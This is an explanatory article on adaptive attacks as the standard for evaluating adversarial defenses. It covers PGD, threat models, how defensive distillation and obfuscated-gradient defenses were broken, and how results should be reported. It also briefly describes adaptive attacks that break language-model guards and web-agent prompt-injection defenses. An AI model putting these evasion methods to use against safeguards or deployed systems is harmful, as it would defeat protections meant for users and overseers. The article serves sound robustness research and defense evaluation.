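# Adaptive attacks as the standard for evaluating adversarial defenses

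## Adversarial examples and how defenses came to be tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, an attacker alters the pixels of a correctly classified photograph by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and the classifier then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Researchers discovered the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. In *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) counted more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defenses since their previous survey, which ran to the start of 2018.

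In this literature, a defense is any change to a model, its training or its inputs that is meant to make adversarial attacks fail. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers soon showed that most published defenses rested on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. The inventors had typically tested their defenses against existing attacks suited to older models. These failures led researchers to consider a defense credible only if someone who knows how it works has tried to break it with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defense once its details are final.

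### One image and a budget

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small color photographs of ten kinds of object, including trucks. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, with three color values per pixel, so a classifier receives a photograph of a truck as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

Defining "changed slightly" requires a measure of distance and a limit. Carlini and colleagues define a changed input $x'$ as an adversarial example for the original $x$ if the distance between them is at most some small $\epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. The limit $\epsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. For images, the most common distance is $\ell_\infty$ ("L-infinity"), the largest change to any single number. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each of the truck image's 3,072 numbers up or down by at most 8 levels, all at once. Many papers write this budget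 as 0.031. Other papers use $\ell_2$, the straight-line distance, or $\ell_0$, the number of pixels changed. None of these distances matches human perception very well, but each is precise enough to test a claim against.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives an image of a truck any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose, such as "frog". Targeted attacks are harder, so a successful one is a more impressive demonstration. A defense makes a stronger claim if it resists untargeted attacks, because it must then rule out every wrong label rather than just one.

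Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each image within the budget.

### How PGD searches

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to look for an adversarial example. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the right answer. PGD leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise that loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote each step as an update of this form:

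$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes the budget allows. For the truck, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Add a random amount between −8 and 8 to each of the 3,072 numbers, so that the search starts at a random point inside the budget.
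2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x L$. For every number, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move every number by $\alpha$ in that direction. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels.
4. Project. This is the operation $\Pi$: any number that has moved more than 8 levels from its original value goes back to the edge of the allowed range.
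5. Repeat from step 2, for example 20 times, and see what label the classifier gives.

Suppose one color value in the truck is 120, so it can end anywhere from 112 to 128. The random start puts it at 117. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so the projection returns it to 128. Twenty steps of 2 could cover 40 levels, and the range is only 16 wide, so a value has enough steps to reverse direction when the gradient changes sign. A targeted version uses the same procedure to lower the loss for the chosen wrong label. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of the full 8 levels.

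Some evidence suggests that PGD searches well. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that the gradient points in a useful direction, and much of the later trouble came from defenses that made this assumption false.

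### What the attacker can see

A white-box attacker has full access to the model's architecture, its weights and the defense, so they can compute the gradient in step 2 directly. If the defense draws random numbers when it runs, the attacker knows their distribution but not the specific values drawn.

A black-box attacker has no access to the model's weights. Some query the model and use its answers, which may include confidence scores or only the winning label. Others use a transfer attack, in which they train or download a substitute model, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the resulting image to the target. This works because an image that fools one network often fools another, even when the two have different architectures and training data. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) showed in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that transfer attacks still work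 on commercial systems. They ran ordinary PGD on public image models, mostly at a budget of 8/255, and the altered images misled production vision-language models.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a defense known as adversarial training. They then tested it under several of these conditions, always at a budget of 8 levels.

| Attack | Network that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
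|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | The target itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | An independently trained copy (transfer) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on ordinary images (transfer) | 86.0% |

Someone who had run only the attack in the last row would have concluded that the network was almost invulnerable.

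### Why testing a defense differs from testing accuracy

Clean accuracy is an average over a test set that is the same for every model. Ten thousand images are enough to estimate it to within about a percentage point.

Robust accuracy concerns the worst input that an opponent can find. Each of the truck's numbers can take up to 17 values within the budget, so the count of permitted images is $17^{3072}$, a number with some 3,780 digits. The network is robust on the truck only if it classifies every one of them correctly. Random trials barely help. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. They write the quantity of interest as a worst-case loss:

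$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\,:\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

The outer average is easy to estimate by sampling images, but nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. An attack such as PGD only approximates it from below.

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. The three white-box rows of the table use the same network and the same budget, and accuracy fell from 56.1% to 45.8% only because the attack improved. A better attack might lower it further. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the two options for an evaluator. One is to prove a lower bound, which is sound but difficult. The other is to construct attacks and accept an upper bound, which may be worthless if the attacks are weak.

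Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that an attacker needs to show only one way past a defense, while the defender must show that no attack can succeed. A long list of failed attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness if none of them was designed with the defense in mind.

### The breaks of 2016 to 2018

The field first learned this lesson from defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network, recorded its class probabilities, and trained a second network of the same shape on those probabilities instead of the plain labels. During both rounds of training, they divided the networks' raw class scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities, and they set the temperature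 back to 1 when the network was in use. The success rate of an existing targeted attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. They explained that distillation shrank the gradients that attackers rely on by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) of the University of California, Berkeley, explained why the attack had failed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They found that a network trained at temperature 100 learns to make its raw scores about 100 times larger. At temperature 1, those scores push the output to almost exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and the gradient becomes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The adversarial examples still existed, but the attack had no usable gradient for finding them. Carlini and Wagner divided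 the scores by the temperature again before computing gradients, made two other minor changes, and pushed 96.4% of MNIST images into a wrong class of their choice while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it gives no evidence that distillation helped.

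Days later Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, replied with experiments in which the defense also withstood FGSM. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this result in August, reporting that FGSM failed on distilled networks even after they rescaled the scores, though they could not explain why. They also presented three new attacks, one for each of the common distance measures. All three succeeded on every image they tried, which showed that the earlier result reflected a weakness of FGSM rather than the robustness of distilled networks.

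By then many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Six of the ten were much weaker than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who did not know that a detector existed. Against attacks built for each detector, five methods added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

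One of the ten defenses shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. It retrains a digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner built their examples against the original, unprotected network, the retrained network flagged 98.5% of them. Their attacks on the retrained network itself succeeded every time, and the average $\ell_2$ change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

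The third episode involved defense papers accepted to the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's leading venues. Athalye and two colleagues studied the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the team named obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense, by design, left an attacker with gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. This is a form of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. The team worked around the problem mainly by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the component that blocked them, or by averaging gradients over many random draws. Staying within each paper's stated threat model, they broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially.

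One defense randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors had dismissed an attack over all the random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Another defense, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros. When it was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 80% to 30% at a budget of 0.031, the same as in the truck example. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The partially broken defense used a generative model to clean up MNIST digits, and the attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. The two papers whose claims survived used adversarial training or a close variant of it.

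Athalye and colleagues concluded that every proposal for a defense must include an attempt at an adaptive attack. But by their own account, the ICLR papers had also argued for robustness to adaptive attacks, and some had tried attacks of their own design that were too weak. Defenses have continued to appear more robust than they are. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that had kept 58.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard bundle of automated attacks. An attack built for that defense reduced its robust accuracy to 29.52%.

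## What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye and colleagues defined an adaptive attack as one that an attacker builds after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. The threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities under which the defense is claimed to hold.

If the inventors of a defense study an attack and then change the defense to stop it, that attack no longer counts as adaptive, because its author designed it for the earlier version. Someone has to design a new attack for the changed defense. Athalye and colleagues compare the attack on the final version to the test data in ordinary machine learning. Researchers keep test data out of development because a model tuned to fit them would get a misleadingly high score, as would a defense tested against an attack it was tuned to stop.

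In the truck example, the attacker must stay within the budget of 8 levels but can run any number of PGD steps. Athalye and colleagues do not count a defense as more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds per image instead of one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to defenses for language models. They accept that a defense can rely on an attack needing more computation than current technology can provide, as encryption does, but not on the cost of running a cluster of graphics processors for a day.

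Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to ask what attack could defeat the defense, and then to show that every plausible candidate fails. Running the best published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their designers tuned them on older defenses. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, illustrated this with a toy cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Moving the letters back by 13 breaks it. Changing the shift to 14 defeats that attack but makes the cipher no more secure. Carlini added that the defenses in well over half of the more than 200 papers then online already worked against an attacker restricted to existing algorithms, so another such defense would solve a problem that had been solved many times.

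### Access and design

An attack is white-box if the attacker can see the internals of the model and its defense, and adaptive if the attacker uses what they know to target that defense. Both white-box and black-box attacks can be adaptive or non-adaptive, though people often use "white-box" and "adaptive" interchangeably.

Defensive distillation has been tested with both non-adaptive and adaptive white-box attacks. Its inventors had full access to the network but ran an existing attack unchanged, so their attack was not adaptive. Carlini and Wagner had the same access and altered the attack to suit distilled networks, which made theirs adaptive.

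Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) use the term "pure black-box attack" in *Beware the Black-Box* for a transfer attack whose substitute model is trained only on the original images and labels. This attack is not adaptive, because its procedure is the same for every defense.

A black-box attack can still depend heavily on knowing how a defense works. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) examined a defense that adjusts each incoming image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. This disrupts attacks that rely on confidence scores. But it almost never changes the label, so Croce and colleagues chose an existing attack that uses only the final label, without weights or gradients. With 10,000 queries, the attack reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 66.6%, compared with the 79.2% reported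 by the defense's inventors. The same classifier without the defense also scored 66.6%.

Inventors can test their own defenses with adaptive attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defense against attackers who query a model repeatedly and keep each change to an image that raises their score. The defense sets traps where every small change seems to lower the score. To test it, its inventors altered a standard query attack to sometimes accept a worse image, so that it could escape the traps. The defense did worse against this attack than against the others, but still at least as well as the best rival method.

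Mahmood and colleagues use "adaptive" more loosely, for an attacker who queries the defended model, relabels the training images with its answers and trains a substitute model on them. The substitute then imitates the defended model more closely, but the attacker doesn't need to know how the defense works or design anything around it, so the attack is at best a borderline case under Athalye and colleagues' definition.

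Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the defense. Carlini and Wagner's study of detectors included a "limited-knowledge" attacker who knows the detection scheme and its training method but does not have the trained detector. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests defenses for AI systems that operate websites for a user. Its adaptive attacker gets the defense's prompts and decision rules and up to 10 rounds of queries, but no weights or gradients.

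### Who moves last

Suppose a defender can choose between two defenses and an attacker between two attacks. The numbers are robust accuracies in percent, invented for illustration.

| | Attack A | Attack B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense 1 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Defense 2 | 5 | 55 | 5 |

A defender who tests only with attack A picks defense 1 and reports 60% accuracy. An attacker who sees this choice uses attack B, and accuracy falls to 10%. Switching to defense 2 does not help, because the attacker then switches to attack A and accuracy falls to 5%. The defender can guarantee at most 10% accuracy.

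If the attacker had to commit first, the defender would answer A with defense 1 and keep 60, or answer B with defense 2 and keep 55. The attacker would therefore choose B, and accuracy would be 55. Writing $R(d,a)$ for the robust accuracy of defense $d$ under attack $a$, the general rule is

$$\max_{d}\,\min_{a}\,R(d,a)\;\le\;\min_{a}\,\max_{d}\,R(d,a)$$

The left side is the result when the defender commits first, here 10, and the right side is the result when the attacker commits first, here 55. To see why the inequality always holds, let $d^*$ be the defender's best first move and $a^*$ the attacker's. The worst-case result for $d^*$ cannot exceed $R(d^*,a^*)$, since $a^*$ is one of the attacks it might face. And $R(d^*,a^*)$ cannot exceed the result of the best reply to $a^*$, since $d^*$ is one of the possible replies.

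The left side is the relevant one for a classifier in use, because the owner releases the classifier before attackers choose what to try. Testing with a fixed attack reverses this order. The resulting number can be even higher than the right side, as the 60 is here, because nobody chose attack A for being hard to resist.

The table also shows why Carlini and colleagues object to statements such as "defense 1 is more robust against A, and defense 2 is more robust against B". An attacker facing defense 1 will use B. They recommend running every attack on every defense and counting an image as correctly classified only if all the attacks fail on it. Defense 1 would then score at most 10, and less if A succeeds on some images where B fails.

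The title of *The Attacker Moves Second* refers to this order. Nasr and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on 12 language-model defenses. Most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a guard stopped almost every attempt by a fixed attack but failed in about one episode in three once the attacker could revise the attack.

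### The attacker who does not know

An oblivious attacker does not know that the defense exists. Carlini and Wagner called this the "zero-knowledge" attacker in 2017 and modeled it by making adversarial examples on the unprotected network. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, uses the term differently, for black-box attackers who query the system. Some later papers cited Carlini and Wagner's work as a precedent for claiming robustness against oblivious attackers alone.

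In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying the oblivious attacker as a threat model. They report that the 2017 authors regret not making clear that they included this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it.

Stopping an oblivious attacker is almost no evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who knows about it. The digit classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, described earlier, caught nearly all of the oblivious attacker's images and none of the informed attacker's. Defenders also can't count on attackers staying ignorant, since security engineers assume that a system's design will become known (Kerckhoffs' principle). Carlini and colleagues extend the objection to researchers who have no real attacker in mind and study adversarial examples to measure worst-case reliability or the gap between machines and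 people. These researchers also want to know how badly a model can fail, and an attacker who lacks the most useful information, knowledge of the defense, is a poor test of that.

A defense's failure against an oblivious attacker is still informative. Athalye and colleagues did not need to tailor an attack to a proposed detector that judged images by their distance to neighboring data, because adversarial examples that fooled the original classifier with high confidence also got past the detector.

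### Hard cases

An attack is adaptive when evaluators choose or design it by reasoning about the particular defense they are testing. An attack tailored to an earlier defense is no longer adaptive if they reuse it without considering how to change it for the new one. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that defense papers often did this. Existing attacks are still worth running, since Carlini and colleagues note that they have broken many defenses without modification. An adaptive attack also does not have to be original. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses with well-known techniques, which they selected and combined after studying each defense.

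The same test applies to an attack that changes only the step size and the number of iterations. Sometimes these settings are what keeps an attack from succeeding. According to Mahmood and colleagues, Tramèr's team weakened Ensemble Diversity, a defense that trains several networks to disagree about the wrong labels, by running more iterations. In other cases tuning cannot help. If a distilled network's gradients round to zero, their signs are also zero, so PGD never moves the image from its starting point, however many steps it takes. Carlini and colleagues treat careful tuning as the basic level of an evaluation and expect the evaluator to also ask why existing attacks might be failing.

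Some researchers have tried to give the defender the last move by letting the defense change while it is in use. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) introduces dent, a method that updates the model on the inputs it receives, and claims a "last move advantage" because the update always follows the attack. Dent raised the robust accuracy of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models by more than 20 points under AutoAttack. But the defender chooses the update rule beforehand, and an attacker who knows the rule can run it privately and plan for the result.

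Croce and colleagues tested nine other defenses that optimize something during use, and all nine were less robust than reported. One of them corrects a network's internal activations afresh for every image. Its inventors considered an adaptive attack infeasible and attacked only the underlying network. When Croce and colleagues repeated this test with 20-step PGD at a small budget of 2/255, the defense kept 34.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 9.5% when they ran the same attack with gradients that took the corrections into account, and to 5.6% with a stronger version of PGD. Four of the nine defenses weakened an already robust model. Two of the original papers had reported adaptive attacks that did no better than ordinary ones, which is a sign that the adaptation had failed.

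The problem is harder when the defender trains a new model after the attacked images arrive, a setting that *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning* (2021) formalized. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021), the attacker knows the whole training procedure but not the random choices the defender makes after the attack. The attacker cannot tell exactly which model will result, so they attack a representative set of the models that the procedure might produce. This broke earlier defenses of this kind. *A Research Agenda* (2019) expresses some hope for a model that updates so unpredictably that an attacker's full copy soon stops matching it. *Self-Evolving Defense* describes a guard for language models that learns from the attacks it meets. By the definition above, an adaptive attacker would also know how the guard learns, because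 that is part of the defense.

Protective image perturbation tools such as Fawkes and LowKey slightly alter a user's photographs before the user posts them, so that a facial recognition model trained on the photographs will fail to recognize the user later. The user has to act first, and cannot revise a picture once a company has copied it. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, first confirmed that the tools worked on an ordinary model, which misidentified protected users 55–77% of the time and unprotected users 8% of the time. When they then ran the public tools on other people's faces and trained the model to ignore the changes, the protection disappeared.

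They also found that a company could defeat the tools by waiting, even if it did not know they existed. A facial recognition model from March 2021 was immune to Fawkes, released in July 2020. Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had used the earlier version. Version 1.0 fooled one newer model every time, but that model's error rate was only 6% when a user had protected half of their pictures with the old version and half with the new one.

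Artists are in the same position when they use Glaze, which alters artworks so that an image generator trained on them will not learn the artist's style. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that future attacks could defeat the tool. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) got around Glaze and two similar tools with simple methods, such as adding random noise to the picture and running a standard upscaling program. Glaze's developers responded with version 2.1, which resists those attacks, but the update cannot protect pictures that people have already downloaded.

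A company can replace a classifier that fails, but a published picture has to withstand every attack invented while it is still worth copying. An evaluation that uses only today's tools therefore overstates the picture's protection, even if the adaptive attack is well designed. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, removed six kinds of protection by giving general-purpose image models instructions such as "Denoise this image". They assumed no knowledge of how any scheme worked, and still did better than the specialized attacks they compared against. They also built their denoising model into the design of two protection schemes to let the defender adapt, and the model could still remove the new perturbations.

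## Stating the threat model and reporting the result

Only the threat model limits an adaptive attacker, so a defense without one gives an evaluator nothing definite to test. Suppose researchers say only that their classifier is "robust to adversarial examples". If they mean every possible change to an image, the claim is trivially false, because an attacker can paint over the pictured object until nobody could recognize it. If they mean a narrower set of changes that they never wrote down, they can dismiss any successful attack as outside that set, and no experiment can prove them wrong. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat the threat model as part of the defense and ask for one even from researchers who have no real attacker in mind.

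Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. Anyone with the model and the test set can refute it by pushing accuracy below 90% while changing each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale.

### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

The attacker's goal is the kind of mistake that counts as a success. For an image classifier, it may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label. The makers of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless.

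The attacker's capabilities are the changes the attacker is allowed to make. A threat model has to limit them, because an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the network's weights or plant a backdoor during training, and defenses against adversarial examples aren't meant to stop that. For images, the usual limit is a maximum distance from the original image under a chosen metric. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters, but the altered program must still do its damage.

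A perturbation budget should be small enough that an attack within it can't change an image's correct label. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, found that some budgets used in DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, break this rule. Its developers tested CIFAR-10 models at $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, about three and six times the usual value, and used budgets up to 0.6 in other experiments. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into a solid gray square.

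Athalye and colleagues noticed that researchers used "white-box", "grey-box" and "black-box" for slightly different assumptions about what the attacker knows. They suggest listing that knowledge instead: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, and either the random values drawn at test time or only their distribution. If the weights are secret, researchers proposing a defense should also state whether the attacker can query the model, and whether the answers include scores or only the top label. Athalye and colleagues find a threat model convincing only if the attacker has at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access.

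*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) still uses the labels "black-box" and "white-box". This taxonomy, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, calls everything between the two "gray-box". That covers both an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights and one who knows both but not the training data. Its definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive ones, so a paper that follows NIST's terms still has to state whether its attack used the defense's details.

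### Two measures of robustness

Once the threat model fixes a distance $\mathcal{D}$, researchers measure robustness in two standard ways. One is the expected worst-case loss within the budget, whose formula appeared earlier. The other is the expected minimum distance to an adversarial example:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'\in A_{x,y}} \mathcal{D}(x,x')\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $A_{x,y}$ is the set of inputs that count as successes. For an untargeted attack, this set contains every $x'$ with $f(x')\neq y$. For a targeted attack, it contains every $x'$ with $f(x')=t$, where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The second measure needs no budget and suits attacks that search for the smallest successful change. Such an attack should always succeed eventually, so its success rate is not very informative and evaluators should report the distance.

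Suppose the nearest adversarial examples to four images lie at distances of 2, 3, 5 and 30 levels. An attacker with a budget of 8 can fool the model on three of them, even though the mean distance is 10. The median, 4, is a better indicator of this weakness because it falls within the budget. The full list of distances is more useful than either, because readers can use it to calculate robust accuracy at any budget.

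A weak attack flatters the defense on this measure too, because a search that misses the nearest adversarial example reports too large a distance.

### What a defender may keep secret

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns how the system works. Most civilian cryptography now follows this principle, with a public algorithm and a secret key. Users can quickly change a leaked key, but replacing the design of a system already in use is slow and expensive. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to defenses against adversarial examples, assuming that the attacker knows the defense's algorithm even in black-box threat models.

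A defender may still keep a small secret if it behaves like a key. Carlini and colleagues require that the defender be able to replace the secret efficiently after a leak, and that an attacker who queries the system be unable to extract any information about it.

A defense that draws new random numbers for every image meets both conditions. An attacker who learns one draw can't use it on the next image, and can't infer later draws from earlier answers. The attacker still knows the distribution and can plan for it, as Athalye and colleagues did when they broke a defense that randomly resized and padded images.

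A defense that adds the same secret vector to every image's class scores fails the second condition. Suppose the network gives an image of a truck the scores (6.0, 1.0, 0.5) and the secret vector is (−2.0, 0.7, 1.1), so the user sees (4.0, 1.7, 1.6). An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the original scores and subtract them from the published ones to recover the secret vector after a single query.

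Keeping a network's weights secret is also doubtful protection. If they leak, replacing them means retraining, and the new network may share the old one's weaknesses. In Mądry and colleagues' transfer test, adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy fooled the original network on many images.

### What counts as a break

Anyone testing a defense's claims must also stay within its threat model. If the inventors claim robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of at most 1.5, an attack that uses $\ell_\infty$ changes of at most 0.1 does not disprove their claim. Carlini and colleagues still consider such a result useful, since it may show that the defense has little practical value. Athalye and colleagues point out that ignoring the threat model often makes it easy to find invisible changes that fool a model. Because they stayed within the threat model, they could show that the original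 evaluations were inadequate.

Mądry and colleagues designed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 for $\ell_\infty$ changes below 0.031, but DEEPSEC also tested it against attacks that use other distance metrics. Carlini accepts such tests, provided evaluators state plainly that they have left the original threat model.

This rule tempts inventors to write a threat model that excludes the attacks they fear, for example by allowing the attacker only 100 gradient steps. Carlini and colleagues see few reasonable threat models in which an attacker can compute 100 steps but not 1,000. A white-box attacker runs the steps on a private copy of the network, so the defender can't count or stop them. The number of steps needed also varies, since white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but in some cases researchers have needed a million.

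A limit on queries is more defensible because the owner of a hosted model can enforce it, but the limit has to allow for attacks that become more query-efficient. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that black-box attacks with more than 100,000 queries were not unusual. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that recent ones typically use fewer than 1,000.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues ask for clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy, because a defense that makes many mistakes on unaltered inputs may not be worth having. Athalye and colleagues trained an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 95% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' defended network was correct on 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by the 20-step attack. If an attacker alters one image in every 1,000 and always fools the undefended network, that network makes about 51 mistakes per 1,000 images and the defended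 one makes about 127. The defense is then worth using only if a mistake on an altered image does at least 170 times as much harm as a mistake on an unaltered one.

Some defenses reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them. They usually compute a score for each input and reject it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs, so a detection rate of 98% means little on its own. Anyone proposing such a defense should therefore plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of adversarial inputs rejected against the share of clean inputs rejected at every threshold.

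Evaluators should report every attack setting, especially the number of iterations, and explain how they chose it. Settings can change an attack's success rate by an order of magnitude. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied attacks, each tuned to the defense, over a long table of similar, unadapted attacks.

The code and trained weights matter because an eight-page conference paper rarely specifies a defense completely. Athalye's team spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as evaluating them. A defense's inventors should release the model they tested, with a one-line script that runs the whole defense on a given input.

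DEEPSEC shows how reimplementing attacks and defenses can produce misleading results. Its version of FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of MNIST images, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. Its version of adversarial training mixed in clean images, used a small network and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. DEEPSEC then concluded that a weaker form of adversarial training worked better, contrary to earlier results. It also gave no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, which makes many of its comparisons meaningless.

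A paper that compares its defense with earlier ones should quote their accuracy under the strongest known attack. For thermometer encoding with adversarial training, that is the 30% measured under Athalye and colleagues' attack, not the 80% first reported.

### The best attack for each input

Most evaluators run several attacks and need to combine the results. Suppose a model correctly classifies all 100 images in a test set when it is not under attack. Attack A makes it misclassify the first 50, and attack B makes it misclassify the other 50.

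| | Correct under A | Correct under B | Correct under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 images | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Last 50 images | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0% |

An evaluator who reports the result of the more successful attack would write 50%. But an attacker can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works, which leaves 0%. Let $r(x,a)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

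$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a} r(x,a)\;\le\;\min_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} r(x,a)$$

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the left side. Both sides are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, and the left one is at least as tight.

Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this method attack bundling and added it to CleverHans, a software library of attacks. He showed that the gap between accuracy under the best single attack and accuracy under the bundle can approach 100 percentage points. If each of 100 attacks fools the model on a different one of 100 images, accuracy is 99% under any single attack and 0% under the bundle. In practice the gap is often small. On an MNIST model, Goodfellow found that combining 40-step PGD, 1,000-step PGD and random noise was only slightly stronger than 1,000-step PGD alone.

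Bundling assumes that the attacker can try several attacks before committing to one. A white-box attacker can do this on a private copy of the model, but not if the image arrives too late to test them all. With a randomized defense, an image that fools the model once may have done so by chance, so Goodfellow suggests choosing the candidate that does best on average over several runs.

DEEPSEC instead averages over attacks, and even over different distances. As Carlini explains, its score of 60% is how often an attacker fails after picking a distance at random ($\ell_\infty$ half the time, $\ell_2$ 45% and $\ell_0$ 5%) and then a random attack designed for that distance. No real attacker would choose the distance and the attack at random.

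They also computed success rates over different sets of images. Against adversarial training, a single-step attack appeared to succeed 39% of the time and its stronger iterative version only 16.3%. But the first figure covers only the 134 images on which the attack had already fooled an undefended model, so it represents about 52 successes, while the second covers all 1,000 images and represents 163.

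### The checklist and its limits

Carlini and colleagues arranged their recommendations in three tiers.

| Tier | Why it matters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
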